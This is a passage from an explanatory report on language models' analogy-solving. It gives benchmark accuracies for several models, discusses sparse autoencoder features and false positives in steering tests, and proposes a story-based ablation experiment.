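| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people solved 51.5% of the puzzles with letters two places apart. Four of the five models did better, and GPT-5.4 rarely failed. An unfamiliar alphabet is therefore no longer a general obstacle for language models, though some still have specific weaknesses. When asked to correct one wrong letter in a sequence with the wider spacing, Kimi-K3 succeeded 48% of the time, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%.

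These scores don't show which mechanism a model uses, and Long and colleagues make no claim about that. GPT-5.4 also reasons before it answers, and its accuracy on neighbouring letters rose from 89.3% at the lowest effort setting to 99.2% at the highest. A model that works through a puzzle step by step can number the letters and apply the rule explicitly. The experiments on attention heads and added vectors mostly examine how a model produces a single token without such steps. A complete explanation of how current models solve analogies would have to cover both processes. The relation might appear in the written reasoning before any single activation represents the answer.

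### Linking a named feature to an analogy

No study seems to have linked a named sparse autoencoder feature to an analogy that a model drew between two situations. The closest results concern single relations between words. For example, antonym features in Gemma 1 2B help the model continue "hot → cold, big → small", which is a proportional analogy of the simplest kind. Nobody appears to have extended the method to stories or to a concept like inner conflict.

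Tests of whether a model uses relations to draw analogies are likely to produce false positives. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature for a cue word can seem to pass even a steering test, because raising its activation makes the model write that word. Similarly, a feature for "just as" or "is like" could be active in most written analogies, and steering with it could make a model produce more comparisons. Neither result would show that the feature helps the model find the right counterpart.

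A better experiment would give the model two short stories and ask which part of one corresponds to a part of the other, as in this prompt: "Marta runs a farm and dreams of a post in Oslo. Piet serves the king and dreams of joining the rebels. In Piet's story, the farm's counterpart is the". The answer is "king". If Piet serves the rebels and dreams of joining the king, the answer becomes "rebels", although the words are nearly the same. Half of the prompts should mention the dream first, so that the model can't succeed by matching the order in which the parts appear. As with Orwell, the researcher should drop any prompt that the model gets right without Marta's story.

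The researcher would then remove the inner conflict feature and measure how often the model picks Piet's story when asked which of ten stories most resembles Marta's, and how strongly it prefers the right counterpart. If the feature only helps the model recognise a common theme, removing it should affect only the first measure. If it helps match the roles, the model's preference for "king" in one version and "rebels" in the other should also weaken, and by more than when the researcher removes an equally active neighbouring feature. Copying the activation at "king" from one version into the other could show whether the model stores the role there.
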